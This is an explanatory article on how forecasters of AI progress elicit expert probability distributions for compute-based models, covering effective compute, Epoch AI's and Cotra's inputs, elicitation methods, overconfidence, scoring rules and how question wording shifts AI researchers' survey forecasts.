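# Eliciting expert judgements about AI progress and compute for forecasting models

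## Why do AI forecasts need expert judgement?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence systems will reach a given level of ability and how fast they will improve. It is nearly as old as AI research. In 1972 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most respondents expected something like human-level machine intelligence to be at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

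Forecasters can extrapolate from past data or ask people for their judgement. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) calls these two broad approaches statistical and judgmental. Extrapolation works well when there is a suitable measure to plot. Chess has a rating scale, and in 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 in their AI textbook, extended the curve, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human players in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for general machine intelligence in 2020. Researchers have since built indices of overall AI capability, but nobody knows which score would correspond to a machine that can do most human work.

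Many forecasters therefore combine the two methods, using records where they can and elicitation for the rest. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting a person's judgement about an uncertain quantity. Which quantities need it depends on what the forecaster is trying to calculate.

### What a forecasting model calculates

A forecasting model of AI progress is a chain of calculations that begins with quantities such as chip prices and ends with a date, or with a probability for each date. The best-known ones centre on computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a single multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations that go into making an AI system. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts the training of xAI's model Grok 4 at about 5×10^26 FLOP. (FLOP/s, with the "per second",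 is a speed, and describes a chip rather than a training run.)

Numbers this large are easier to handle in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 10^23 FLOP, so Grok 4 took about 3.7 OOM more. Growth rates can also be given in OOM. Fivefold growth per year is 0.7 OOM per year, because 10^0.7 is about 5.

Better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute adjusts for this by measuring how much compute developers would have needed for that result with the algorithms of a fixed reference date. Tom Davidson, who built a forecasting model for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy), gives the example that one FLOP used with 2025 software may achieve as much as ten used with 2020 software. A training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 FLOP of effective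 compute on the 2020 scale.

The training requirement is the effective compute that a modeller assumes is needed to train an AI of a stated capability, often transformative AI (TAI). Open Philanthropy has used the term TAI since 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. It reports that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds like the "fourth industrial revolution" that people often talk about. Ajeya Cotra, a former researcher there, quantified TAI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30% a year, about ten times the present rate, so that output doubles roughly every three years. Open Philanthropy repeats her figure in a report on economic growth.

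These terms are enough for a toy model. Suppose the training requirement is 10^33 FLOP and the largest training run so far has reached 10^27, both on the same scale of effective compute. The gap is 6 OOM. Effective compute in any year is a product of three things: the dollars spent on the largest training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the multiplier from better algorithms. When quantities multiply, their orders of magnitude add, so the growth of the whole is the sum of the three growth rates:

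years until the threshold = gap in OOM ÷ (hardware price-performance + spending + algorithms, each in OOM per year)

If hardware contributes 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, spending 0.40 and algorithms 0.35, total growth is 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and growing by 6 orders of magnitude takes about 6.7 years (6 ÷ 0.9). *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog post looking back at Cotra's forecast, similarly describes the last step of her method as "simple division".

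Each extra OOM in the gap adds 1.1 years to the wait, whatever the gap's size. The wait is the gap divided by the growth rate, so a drop in growth changes it more than an equal rise. If growth is a third lower, at 0.6, the wait lengthens by 3.3 years, but if it is a third higher, at 1.2, the wait shortens by only 1.7.

### Where the data stop

There are decent records of the growth rates. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages include a public database of more than 3,700 machine-learning models going back to 1950. Its *Trends in AI* dashboard shows that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, which is consistent with the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports since 2020.

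Algorithms are harder to observe. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, gives three estimates of how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed level of performance to halve. The estimates are 8, 6 and 7½ months, equivalent to between 0.45 and 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Their agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the fastest estimate comes from a remark that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, introduced with "I'd guess".

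| Input | Recent yearly growth | In OOM a year | Toy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance | 1.49× | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Spending on training | 3.5× | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Algorithms | about 3× | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Total | about 16× | 1.19 | 0.90 |

At the recent total of 1.19 OOM a year, the toy model's gap would close in five years rather than 6.7. The model's lower figure of 0.9 is an average over the whole period that allows for some slowing. How much slowing to allow for is a matter of judgement, because past growth doesn't show when the growth will end. Two recent trends changed pace within a couple of years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September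 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering came out. For models without that training, the pace was 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended both trends in early 2024 would probably have predicted too much growth in chips and too little in capabilities.

Spending on AI training runs must eventually slow, because it is growing much faster than the world economy. When Epoch AI published a forecasting model in 2023, its researchers needed a ceiling on this spending. They tentatively gave an 80% probability range of 0.0137% to 1.46% for the largest share of world output that anyone would spend on one training run. Using the model's figure for world output in 2023, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. No dataset could have narrowed the range much, because no one has ever spent close to the upper figure on a training run.

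The training requirement is even harder to estimate, because nobody has trained a transformative AI and there is no case to measure. Epoch AI, in an explainer on Cotra's report, divides the forecasting problem into how much compute such a system needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. It calls the first part "significantly trickier", since the second at least has trends to extend. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reasoned from the human brain, and within her favoured family of assumptions the median requirement still ranged from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. The median depended on how long a stretch of activity the AI must learn from before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty. In the toy model, a difference of seven orders of magnitude shifts the forecast date by almost eight years.

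However, an input can come from data and still depend on someone's opinion about which data apply. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress is the best-documented case. Her main source covered image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She thought progress towards a transformative system would be slower than on a narrow benchmark, so she lowered the rate, to about 30% a year according to the retrospective. The retrospective compares this with a later estimate of 200% a year for leading models, while her figures for spending and hardware were close. Her adjustment explains about a third of the shortfall, measured in OOM, and the rest was already in the image-recognition figure. The wait in the toy model is about nine years with her 30% in place of 0.35 OOM, and under six with 200%.

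Epoch AI's researchers first set the rate of algorithmic progress by an internal poll. In July 2023 they replaced the poll with a rate measured in computer vision, but they had to multiply that rate by a factor for how far progress in computer vision carries over to potentially transformative systems. They used a poll to estimate this factor, and the specification they published implies a middle value of about two-thirds.

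### Distributions in place of single numbers

A person who knows little about a quantity should be able to give a probability distribution over its possible values instead of a single value. For example, they might give a 20% chance that the training requirement is below 10^30 FLOP, a 50% chance that it is between 10^30 and 10^35, and a 30% chance that it is higher.

Forecasters usually describe a distribution by its percentiles. A percentile is the value that the quantity has a stated chance of falling below, and the 50th percentile is the median. One polled input in the 2023 model is how many times as much text a human judge needs as a perfect statistical reasoner to tell a machine's writing from a person's. Epoch AI gives this multiple a 15th percentile of 9.84, a median of 53.1 and an 85th percentile of 290. The researchers therefore thought there was a 15% chance that the true multiple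 was below 9.84 and a 15% chance that it was above 290. They call it perhaps the most subjective number in the model. The decimal places come from fitting a smooth curve and don't indicate how much anyone knew.

When the inputs are distributions, a single division no longer gives the answer, so modellers use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws one value at random from each input's distribution, runs the model, records the result and repeats this many times. In the toy model, one draw might pair a gap of 4 OOM with growth of 1.0 OOM a year and give four years. Another might pair 9 OOM with 0.6 and give fifteen. After ten thousand draws, the share of results at or below ten years is the model's probability that the threshold arrives within a decade.

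Epoch AI ran its model this way and counted, for each year, the share of runs in which effective compute had passed the requirement. With default settings, the share was 57% by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Its researchers say these figures are not their overall view after weighing everything, including their doubts about the model.

### Who counts as an expert

There is no formal qualification in the future of AI, so whoever runs an elicitation has to decide whom to ask. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) wrote to researchers who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues, and got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted advice on how to forecast AI rather than forecasts, so they looked mainly for experience in economics, technology forecasting or AI forecasting. They invited 32 people, and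 15 took part.

The choice of experts can change the forecast. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a much-cited earlier survey with 170 respondents. Only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, as *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, a small specialism devoted to building machines with broad, human-like ability. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the groups from that specialism expected human-level AI soonest, as might be expected, since people who think a goal is far out of reach seldom make a career of it.

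Five kinds of experts contribute to AI forecasts, and they know different things. Machine-learning researchers can say which algorithmic gains look repeatable. Staff at AI laboratories see results and budgets first, but they have a stake in how their employer's future looks. Hardware specialists know what chip factories can deliver, and economists know something about how much of its output a society will put into one technology. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers of forecasting tournaments have picked for their accuracy in earlier rounds. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) distinguishes them by their consistent accuracy in stating probabilities. They may know little about AI when they start.

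Building AI and forecasting it are different skills. An engineer who changes a training method soon learns whether the change worked, but one who predicts human-level AI in 2045 may retire before learning whether the prediction was right. Forecasting also requires skills the job does not teach, such as assigning probabilities that match how often similar predictions come true. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that, in a long-running study, experts predicted political outcomes less well than crude statistical extrapolation did. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting, and that answers to many questions differ so widely that only a limited number of respondents can be close to the truth.

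More information does not seem to resolve experts' disagreements about AI timelines. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, with researchers directing and checking the text.) They also point out that the field lacks forecasts whose outcomes are known, so nobody can tell which of the disagreeing experts to trust.

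Grace and colleagues argue that, because AI researchers know the technology, they are still among the people best placed to make an educated guess, provided that others weigh it alongside hardware trends, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters. Individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular, and experts who know these trends can use them. This argument is strongest for the growth rates in the toy model, because each has a past trend and a profession that studies it, whereas the training requirement has neither. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, superforecasters and others answered questions relevant to Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* records that they forecast hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency,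 but not the training requirement.

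## How is a probability distribution drawn out of one expert?

Experts rarely have a finished probability distribution in mind, so in an elicitation interview a facilitator usually asks the expert for a handful of simple judgements and builds a distribution from them. Oakley, in *Expert elicitation*, identifies this as one of two main challenges, along with helping the expert to consider uncertainty without being far too sure or far too unsure. He and Tony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software for elicitation. SHELF is mainly for groups but needs only trivial changes to work for one expert. Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, recommend interviewing experts individually first, even when they will later confer, as in the Delphi procedure.

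### Agreeing on the question

The facilitator and the expert begin by writing down exactly what they are estimating. "The price of computing power in 2030" could mean the purchase price of a chip or its hourly rent, with or without adjusting for inflation, for the best chip on sale or the average one in use. Two experts who give different figures may simply have interpreted the phrase differently.

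Bojke and colleagues advise asking experts about quantities they could observe directly, such as proportions, rather than derived statistics such as variances, though they admit they have no empirical evidence for this. They also compared 16 published guidelines and found few points on which all agree. One is that the facilitator should break a complicated quantity into simpler ones, as the toy model does when it splits the wait for transformative AI into a gap and three growth rates.

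Experts may disagree about even the basic terms in AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI and turns them into a software model that can take in probability estimates. The project's members wanted to get these estimates from experts, but they thought it would be unhelpful to ask when high-level machine intelligence will arrive if respondents understood the term differently or rejected the concept.

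They therefore designed a session without numbers, using pile sorting, a technique from anthropology and sociology. The expert gets a set of cards, each with a term related to AI or AI safety, and groups them in whatever way seems useful for understanding the terms, while talking through the reasons. The expert can add cards for missing terms and duplicate a card that belongs in several groups. The interviewer asks why certain cards are together, how the groups relate and whether other people would agree. The team hoped to find out where experts were using different concepts by comparing their final arrangements and the notes from their sessions.

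When the team described the method, it had tried the sessions internally but not with outside experts. It had found no way to summarise the results except through long qualitative discussion, and it planned to collect probabilities but had not yet done so. These trials don't show whether card sorting leads to better forecasts. The worry behind the method is still reasonable, because in Open Philanthropy's experience most people misunderstand its definition of transformative AI.

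### The interview

Once the question is clear, the facilitator and the expert discuss which data exist, how far those data apply, and what could make the answer surprisingly high or low. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends asking experts for written reasons, because they make it easier to spot biases and interpret unusual answers.

The facilitator then asks for the plausible upper and lower bounds before any best guess. Bojke and colleagues suggest this order to guard against anchoring, in which people settle on a starting value and then adjust it too little. For example, an expert who has just said "about 30%" may find it hard to take 70% seriously. However, the bounds could become anchors too.

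Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, works through an example based on SHELF. An expert estimating an unknown proportion sets the range at 0 to 100%, then the median at 30%. To find the lower quartile, the facilitator asks for a point between 0 and 30% where the expert would be equally happy to bet £10 on either side. The expert picks 20%, then sets the upper quartile at 35% in the same way. The expert should think the four resulting ranges (0–20, 20–30, 30–35 and 35–100%) equally likely.

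The software then fits several standard curves to the expert's points and chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared distances from them. In Dstl's example this is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 29% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. Its quartiles are about 22% and 36%, close to the expert's 20% and 35%. But because the curve is symmetrical, its quartiles are equally far from its median, whereas the expert's lower quartile was ten points below the median and the upper quartile only five above it.

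The facilitator shows the expert what the curve implies, particularly at the ends. This curve has a 5th percentile of about 11% and a 95th percentile of about 47%, so the facilitator asks why the true figure is unlikely to be that low or that high. If the expert can easily imagine 60% or more, which has a probability of about 1 in 400 under the curve, then either the expert's answers or the curve must change. The two repeat this until the expert accepts the result.

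Dstl asks for medians and quartiles rather than other statistics because of evidence about what people estimate well. In one experiment, a psychologist showed people grids of 400 red and blue squares for a few seconds each and asked what share was red. In this and similar experiments, the average answer was usually within 5% of the truth. People also judge medians well. However, their estimates of the mean drift towards the median when a sample is skewed, and they struggle with variances and the tails of a distribution. People could see the samples in these experiments, whereas an expert on AI has no sample of past transformative systems to look at, so the same tasks are presumably harder.

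### Asking for values or for probabilities

In the example above, the facilitator fixed the probabilities and the expert supplied the values. It can also be done the other way round.

| Method | What the facilitator fixes | What the expert supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct percentiles | Probabilities, such as 10%, 50% and 90% | The value at each percentile |
| Bisection | Equal odds | Points that cut a range into equally likely halves |
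| Probability of given values | Values, such as 140 and 210 units | The chance of a result below 140 or above 210 |
| Roulette | About ten bins covering the range | 10 to 20 chips, placed in the bins |

In the roulette method, the most physical of these, an expert distributes chips among bins. With 20 chips, each is worth 5%, so an expert who puts four chips in one bin gives it a 20% chance. For *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment of Ovine Footrot?*, the researchers used five-pence coins as chips, with adhesive putty on them so that the vets could stick them to a laminated sheet and easily move them. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and the expert sees the shape of the distribution while making it.

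The chips are too coarse for rare outcomes because an expert can't place a fraction of a chip. The bins also have to suit the quantity. If a facilitator divided a range of 1 to 1,000 into ten equal bins, everything from 1 to 100 would fall in the first. For quantities such as the training requirement, bins that each span one order of magnitude make more sense.

Some evidence suggests that bins reduce overconfidence. Haran asked the same people for probabilities over a set of bins, for 90% intervals, and for 5th and 95th percentiles. The intervals derived from the bins contained the true answer significantly more often than the other two kinds.

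Bojke and colleagues, by contrast, found that bisection and the chips-and-bins method represented people's uncertainty about equally well, with some preference for chips and bins. In this experiment, their first (design in *Supplementary material 2*), participants learned about an invented medical treatment from simulated results, so the researchers could calculate which distribution the data justified and compare it with the one each participant gave. The two findings are compatible if the main difficulty is naming extreme values, because Haran's weaker methods required people to do that directly, while bisection mostly involves judging the middle of the distribution.

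### Ranges that are too narrow

A well-calibrated person's 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that in most experiments the figure is between 30 and 60%. If a person's errors follow a bell curve and their 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, the intervals would have to be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time.

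Expertise doesn't reliably correct overconfidence. McKenzie and colleagues gave 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information-technology professionals. Half the questions concerned the university and half the IT industry, so each group was expert on one half. On questions with percentages as answers, experts' 90% intervals contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. The experts' intervals were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. On the other questions, the figures were 43% for experts and 36% for novices. A separate group of students predicted that the experts' intervals would contain the truth 75% of the time on the percentage questions.

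In a study of real forecasts, *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, experts were less overconfident than laypeople, but fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' 75% intervals. A modeller who consults an expert can hope for a better central estimate, but has much less reason to trust the width of the expert's interval.

Before Epoch AI switched to measured data for its 2023 forecasting model, its poll on algorithmic progress gave an 80% range of 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. The measured rate for computer vision has an 80% range of 0.244 to 0.775. The poll's range was narrower, even though progress towards transformative AI should be harder to estimate than past progress in one well-studied field.

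Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, argue that people realise how little they know, but give overconfident distributions because they don't know how to express that uncertainty. They asked 594 people to spread probability over bins for things like the commuting time of a randomly chosen worker in a given city. Participants were on average about ten percentage points too confident, so bins reduce overconfidence without removing it. Participants who first learned the true median gave better-centred distributions, but these were almost exactly as concentrated as everyone else's. People seemed to estimate how much commuting times vary without widening their distributions to allow for the chance that their beliefs about the city were wrong.

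The same mistake is easy to make with AI trends. A hardware specialist asked about average growth in price-performance over the next decade may report how much growth has varied from year to year, when the model needs the specialist's uncertainty about the average.

Asking the question differently can reduce overconfidence. A paper on the *effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* cites an experiment in which people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they estimated its lower and upper bounds separately. Another way is to ask the expert for a realistic low value, a realistic high value and a best guess, and then how confident they are that the truth lies between the low and high values. The blog post *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study of experts in which 80% intervals from this procedure contained the truth 68.1% of the time,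 which is still too low but much better than usual.

An expert's answers can also contradict each other. An expert might give a 10% chance of an AI capability by 2035 and, a few minutes later, 8% by 2040, although the chance by a later date can't be smaller. The bisection method has a built-in check, because the expert should think the middle two of the four ranges are together as likely as the outer two. Many contradictions probably come from confusion about the task. When Dstl used bisection to ask four analysts for the road distance between Wembley Stadium and Old Trafford, the analysts struggled at first to understand what a quartile was. In the first experiment by Soll and colleagues, 197 people finished the training but failed a three-question quiz on how the response sliders worked.

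Training therefore has to cover the mechanics of the task as well as the biases, and it should include practice questions. There is little evidence that training improves accuracy. McKenzie and colleagues' best result comes from professional auditors, whose 98% intervals contained the truth 93% of the time. The auditors had received detailed training in probability distributions and could revise their answers after a review with the experimenters. But there was no comparison group, so it is unclear whether the training, the review or the auditors' own expertise explains the result.

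### Paying for honest answers

An expert may also have reasons to distort an answer, such as to sound decisive or to avoid embarrassing an employer. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which experts expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. The best-known one, the Brier score, penalises the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

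Suppose an expert believes that an event has a 70% chance and is deciding what probability *q* to state. The expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*²

This is lowest when *q* is 0.7. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, the expert would do best by claiming certainty:

| Stated probability | Expected penalty, squared distance | Expected penalty, plain distance |
|---|---|---|
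| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Soll and colleagues paid participants up to 20 cents a question, using a version of the Brier score extended to several bins. They told participants that accurate answers would earn more, but didn't give them the formula. Participants were still overconfident. A scoring rule can reward people for reporting their beliefs honestly, but it can't help those who mistakenly believe their ranges are wide enough.

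For questions about the distant future, the incentive nearly disappears. Suppose an expert is paid £1,000 minus £1,000 times the penalty. An expert who believes 70% but says 90% loses £40 on average. If the deadline is 24 years away and the expert discounts future money at 5% a year, that £40 is worth about £12 today. Few people would give up a striking public prediction for £12, and the expert may also doubt that the organisers will still exist to pay.

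Transformative AI creates a further problem because it might change what money is worth. If the expert expects a pound to be worth half as much in a world where the event has happened, the answer that maximises the value of the fee falls from an honest 70% to 54%. A question about the training requirement also can't be scored until somebody trains such a system, which might never happen. Organisers can score the same expert on related questions that resolve within a year or two, but doing well on those doesn't guarantee good judgement about 2050.

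### Fitting a curve to Epoch AI's poll

For its 2023 model, Epoch AI polled its staff on the "slowdown factor", which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal reasoner to tell a machine's output from a human expert's. The Direct Approach, the part of the model that estimates the training requirement from how much text a judge must read to do this, uses the factor. Its 15th percentile is 9.84, its median is 53.1 and its 85th percentile is 290, which shows what a fitted curve can imply. Epoch AI doesn't say how many of its staff answered or how it merged their answers.

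A normal distribution would be a poor choice here because it is symmetric, and the 85th percentile is 237 above the median of 53.1 while the 15th is only 43 below it. A normal distribution with that median, wide enough to reach 290 at the 85th percentile, would assign a 41% probability to negative amounts of text.

The ratios are much more even, since 290 is 5.5 times the median and the median is 5.4 times 9.84. This pattern suggests a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. On any bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles lie 1.036 standard deviations from the middle. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm is therefore

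σ = (ln 290 − ln 9.84) ÷ (2 × 1.036) = (5.67 − 2.29) ÷ 2.07 ≈ 1.63

or about 0.7 orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the outer percentiles is 53.4, almost exactly the published median. This close fit doesn't show that the lognormal was right, because Epoch AI imposed that shape itself.

The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which here gives 53.1 × 3.8, or about 200. The mean is much higher than the median because a small chance of very large values pulls it up, and about 79% of the distribution lies below it. A modeller who had to replace the distribution with one "central" number could reasonably choose either the median or the mean, and should say which.

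The curve peaks at about 3.7, which is the most likely value. Dstl suggests asking experts for the "most likely" value as a simpler way of getting the median, which does little harm when the curve is roughly symmetrical. Here, though, the median is 53, about 14 times the peak. An expert who thinks in orders of magnitude would see the peak at 53, because the curve is symmetrical on that scale. Two experts who agree completely could therefore answer the same question with 4 and 53.

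The curve puts a 5% chance on values below 3.6 and a 5% chance on values above about 780. A facilitator reviewing it would ask why both are unlikely, and whoever answered the poll should be able to explain. The curve also puts a little under 1% on values below 1, which are impossible because they would mean that a human judge needs less text than an ideal reasoner, but that probability is small enough to ignore.

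Epoch AI polled its staff in a similar way about how much text a judge would have to read before machine output counts as indistinguishable from an expert's. The 80% range is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Epoch says it anchored the figure to the length of a typical scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens. The implied median is about 21,000, nearly four times the anchor, so the staff did move away from it, but the poll can't show whether they moved far enough.

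## How do wording, time scale and unit change the answers?

Researchers can measure how much the form of a question matters by writing two versions and assigning people to them at random. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has done this in a series of surveys since 2016. It asks researchers who publish at leading AI venues when AI will reach various milestones. Most respondents get a question about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others get a question about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions are about feasibility, not adoption.

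| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and are the years in which the average of all the respondents' distributions reaches 50%. AI Impacts published the December 2024 survey in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table's figures for that survey come from a Hungarian press report, Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). According to Portfolio.hu, the survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies,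 which publish less and less at the venues it draws on.

In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI will become smarter than people. Most of the others were probably working out an answer on the spot, so the wording could easily have influenced what they said.

### A fixed year or a fixed probability

In 2023, half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach the milestone by each of several set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the number of years until they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents kept the same format throughout the survey. The formats are logically equivalent because in both, respondents give three points on one curve of probability against time.

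Respondents who were shown dates put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who were shown probabilities put it 17 years away. Because the formats were assigned at random, a difference this large must come almost entirely from the format.

These two figures depend on curves that AI Impacts fitted to each person's three answers, but the effect is just as clear without the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the medians of the raw answers:

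| Respondents saw | Median answers |
|---|---|
| 10, 20 and 40 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |

The estimated chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years was 30% in one format and 50% in the other. The difference was larger for some milestones. When respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job, about 85% answered 2043 or earlier. But when others gave the probability of this happening by 2043, their median answer was only 50%.

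Nobody has established why this happens, but one plausible explanation is that people treat the numbers in a question as a hint about which answers are reasonable. If the listed dates run to 40 or 50 years, respondents may infer that the event could well take that long, and those who want to leave some probability for each date will assign low probabilities to the early ones.

It is also unclear which format gives better forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature and averaged the two, and AI Impacts has continued to combine them. The 2023 headline date of 2047 therefore depends partly on weighting the two formats equally. Using only one format would have given 2040 or 2057.

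The format does not explain why the forecasts became shorter, though, because even the longer 2023 figure of 34 years was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing surveys that used the same mix of formats can be informative even when the level of each forecast is not.

Where people come from makes a difference of similar size. In 2016, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and those from North America in 74, whereas seniority and citation counts barely predicted the answers. A modeller can reweight a sample after seeing who is in it, but can't correct for question format if the published date comes with no note of the format used. In an interview, the facilitator can easily deal with this by asking the same expert in both formats and having the expert reconcile the answers.

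### All tasks or all occupations

Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the answers even more than changing the question format does. Occupations are made of tasks, so once high-level machine intelligence can do every task better and more cheaply than people, full automation of labour should already be possible or follow shortly. Yet respondents in 2023 placed full automation 69 years later. The gap was only ten years for the dates to which they gave a 10% chance, which were 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation.

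Grace and colleagues don't know the reason, but they point out two other differences between the questions. Only the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. And before forecasting full automation, respondents had considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

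That last exercise may explain a good deal, since it draws attention to the hardest cases. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an earlier survey, suggests how much these cases matter. It asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 to forecast the share of paid human tasks that AI could do. The median respondent put it at 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave a 50% chance of 90% within 25 years, and of 99% within 50, so they expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. A respondent who takes "every task" to mean nearly every task could easily give a date decades earlier than one who has just been picturing the last profession to be automated.

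The 2023 survey also included an indirect question, in which respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they began working in it. The researchers extended that pace and got a median projection of 19 years. The survey therefore gives a wait of 19, 24 or 93 years for something like human-level AI, depending on the question. Adamczewski found that the task figure had circulated far more widely than the occupation figure, and suggested combining the two. His combined estimate, which also averages respondents' answers differently, has a median of 2073.

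Wording doesn't always matter this much. In the same survey, each respondent answered two of four differently worded questions about the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. But wording can greatly change other groups' estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

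### Contradictions within one panel

Comparing two random groups can't show that any one person is inconsistent. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 comes closer, because its participants answered overlapping questions in a survey at the end. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that about 26% of superforecasters gave a probability of 50% or more to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%.

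The later deadline can account for an increase only among people whose own 50% date falls in 2071 or 2072, and a quarter of the experts would have to fit that description. More likely, "agree" and "at least 50%" mean different things to people. Someone who thinks AGI is coming this century might tick "agree" to express a general outlook, then write 30% when asked for a number.

That explanation does not fit another pair of answers. The tournament defined transformative AI as AI that causes world output in some year to exceed 115% of its previous peak, a lower bar than Cotra's 20 to 30% growth a year. The median superforecaster gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070. A separate question asked about the same growth by 2100 without mentioning AI, and the median answer was 3%. Experts gave 16% for the first question and 10% for the second. If everyone who answered both questions had been consistent,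 the median for 2100 could not have been lower. Forecasters who read the words "transformative AI" apparently thought of reasons for rapid growth that they did not consider when asked only about output.

The superforecasters' contradiction is small in absolute terms, and 3% and 3.75% may both mean "very unlikely". The experts' contradiction is large enough to change a forecast.

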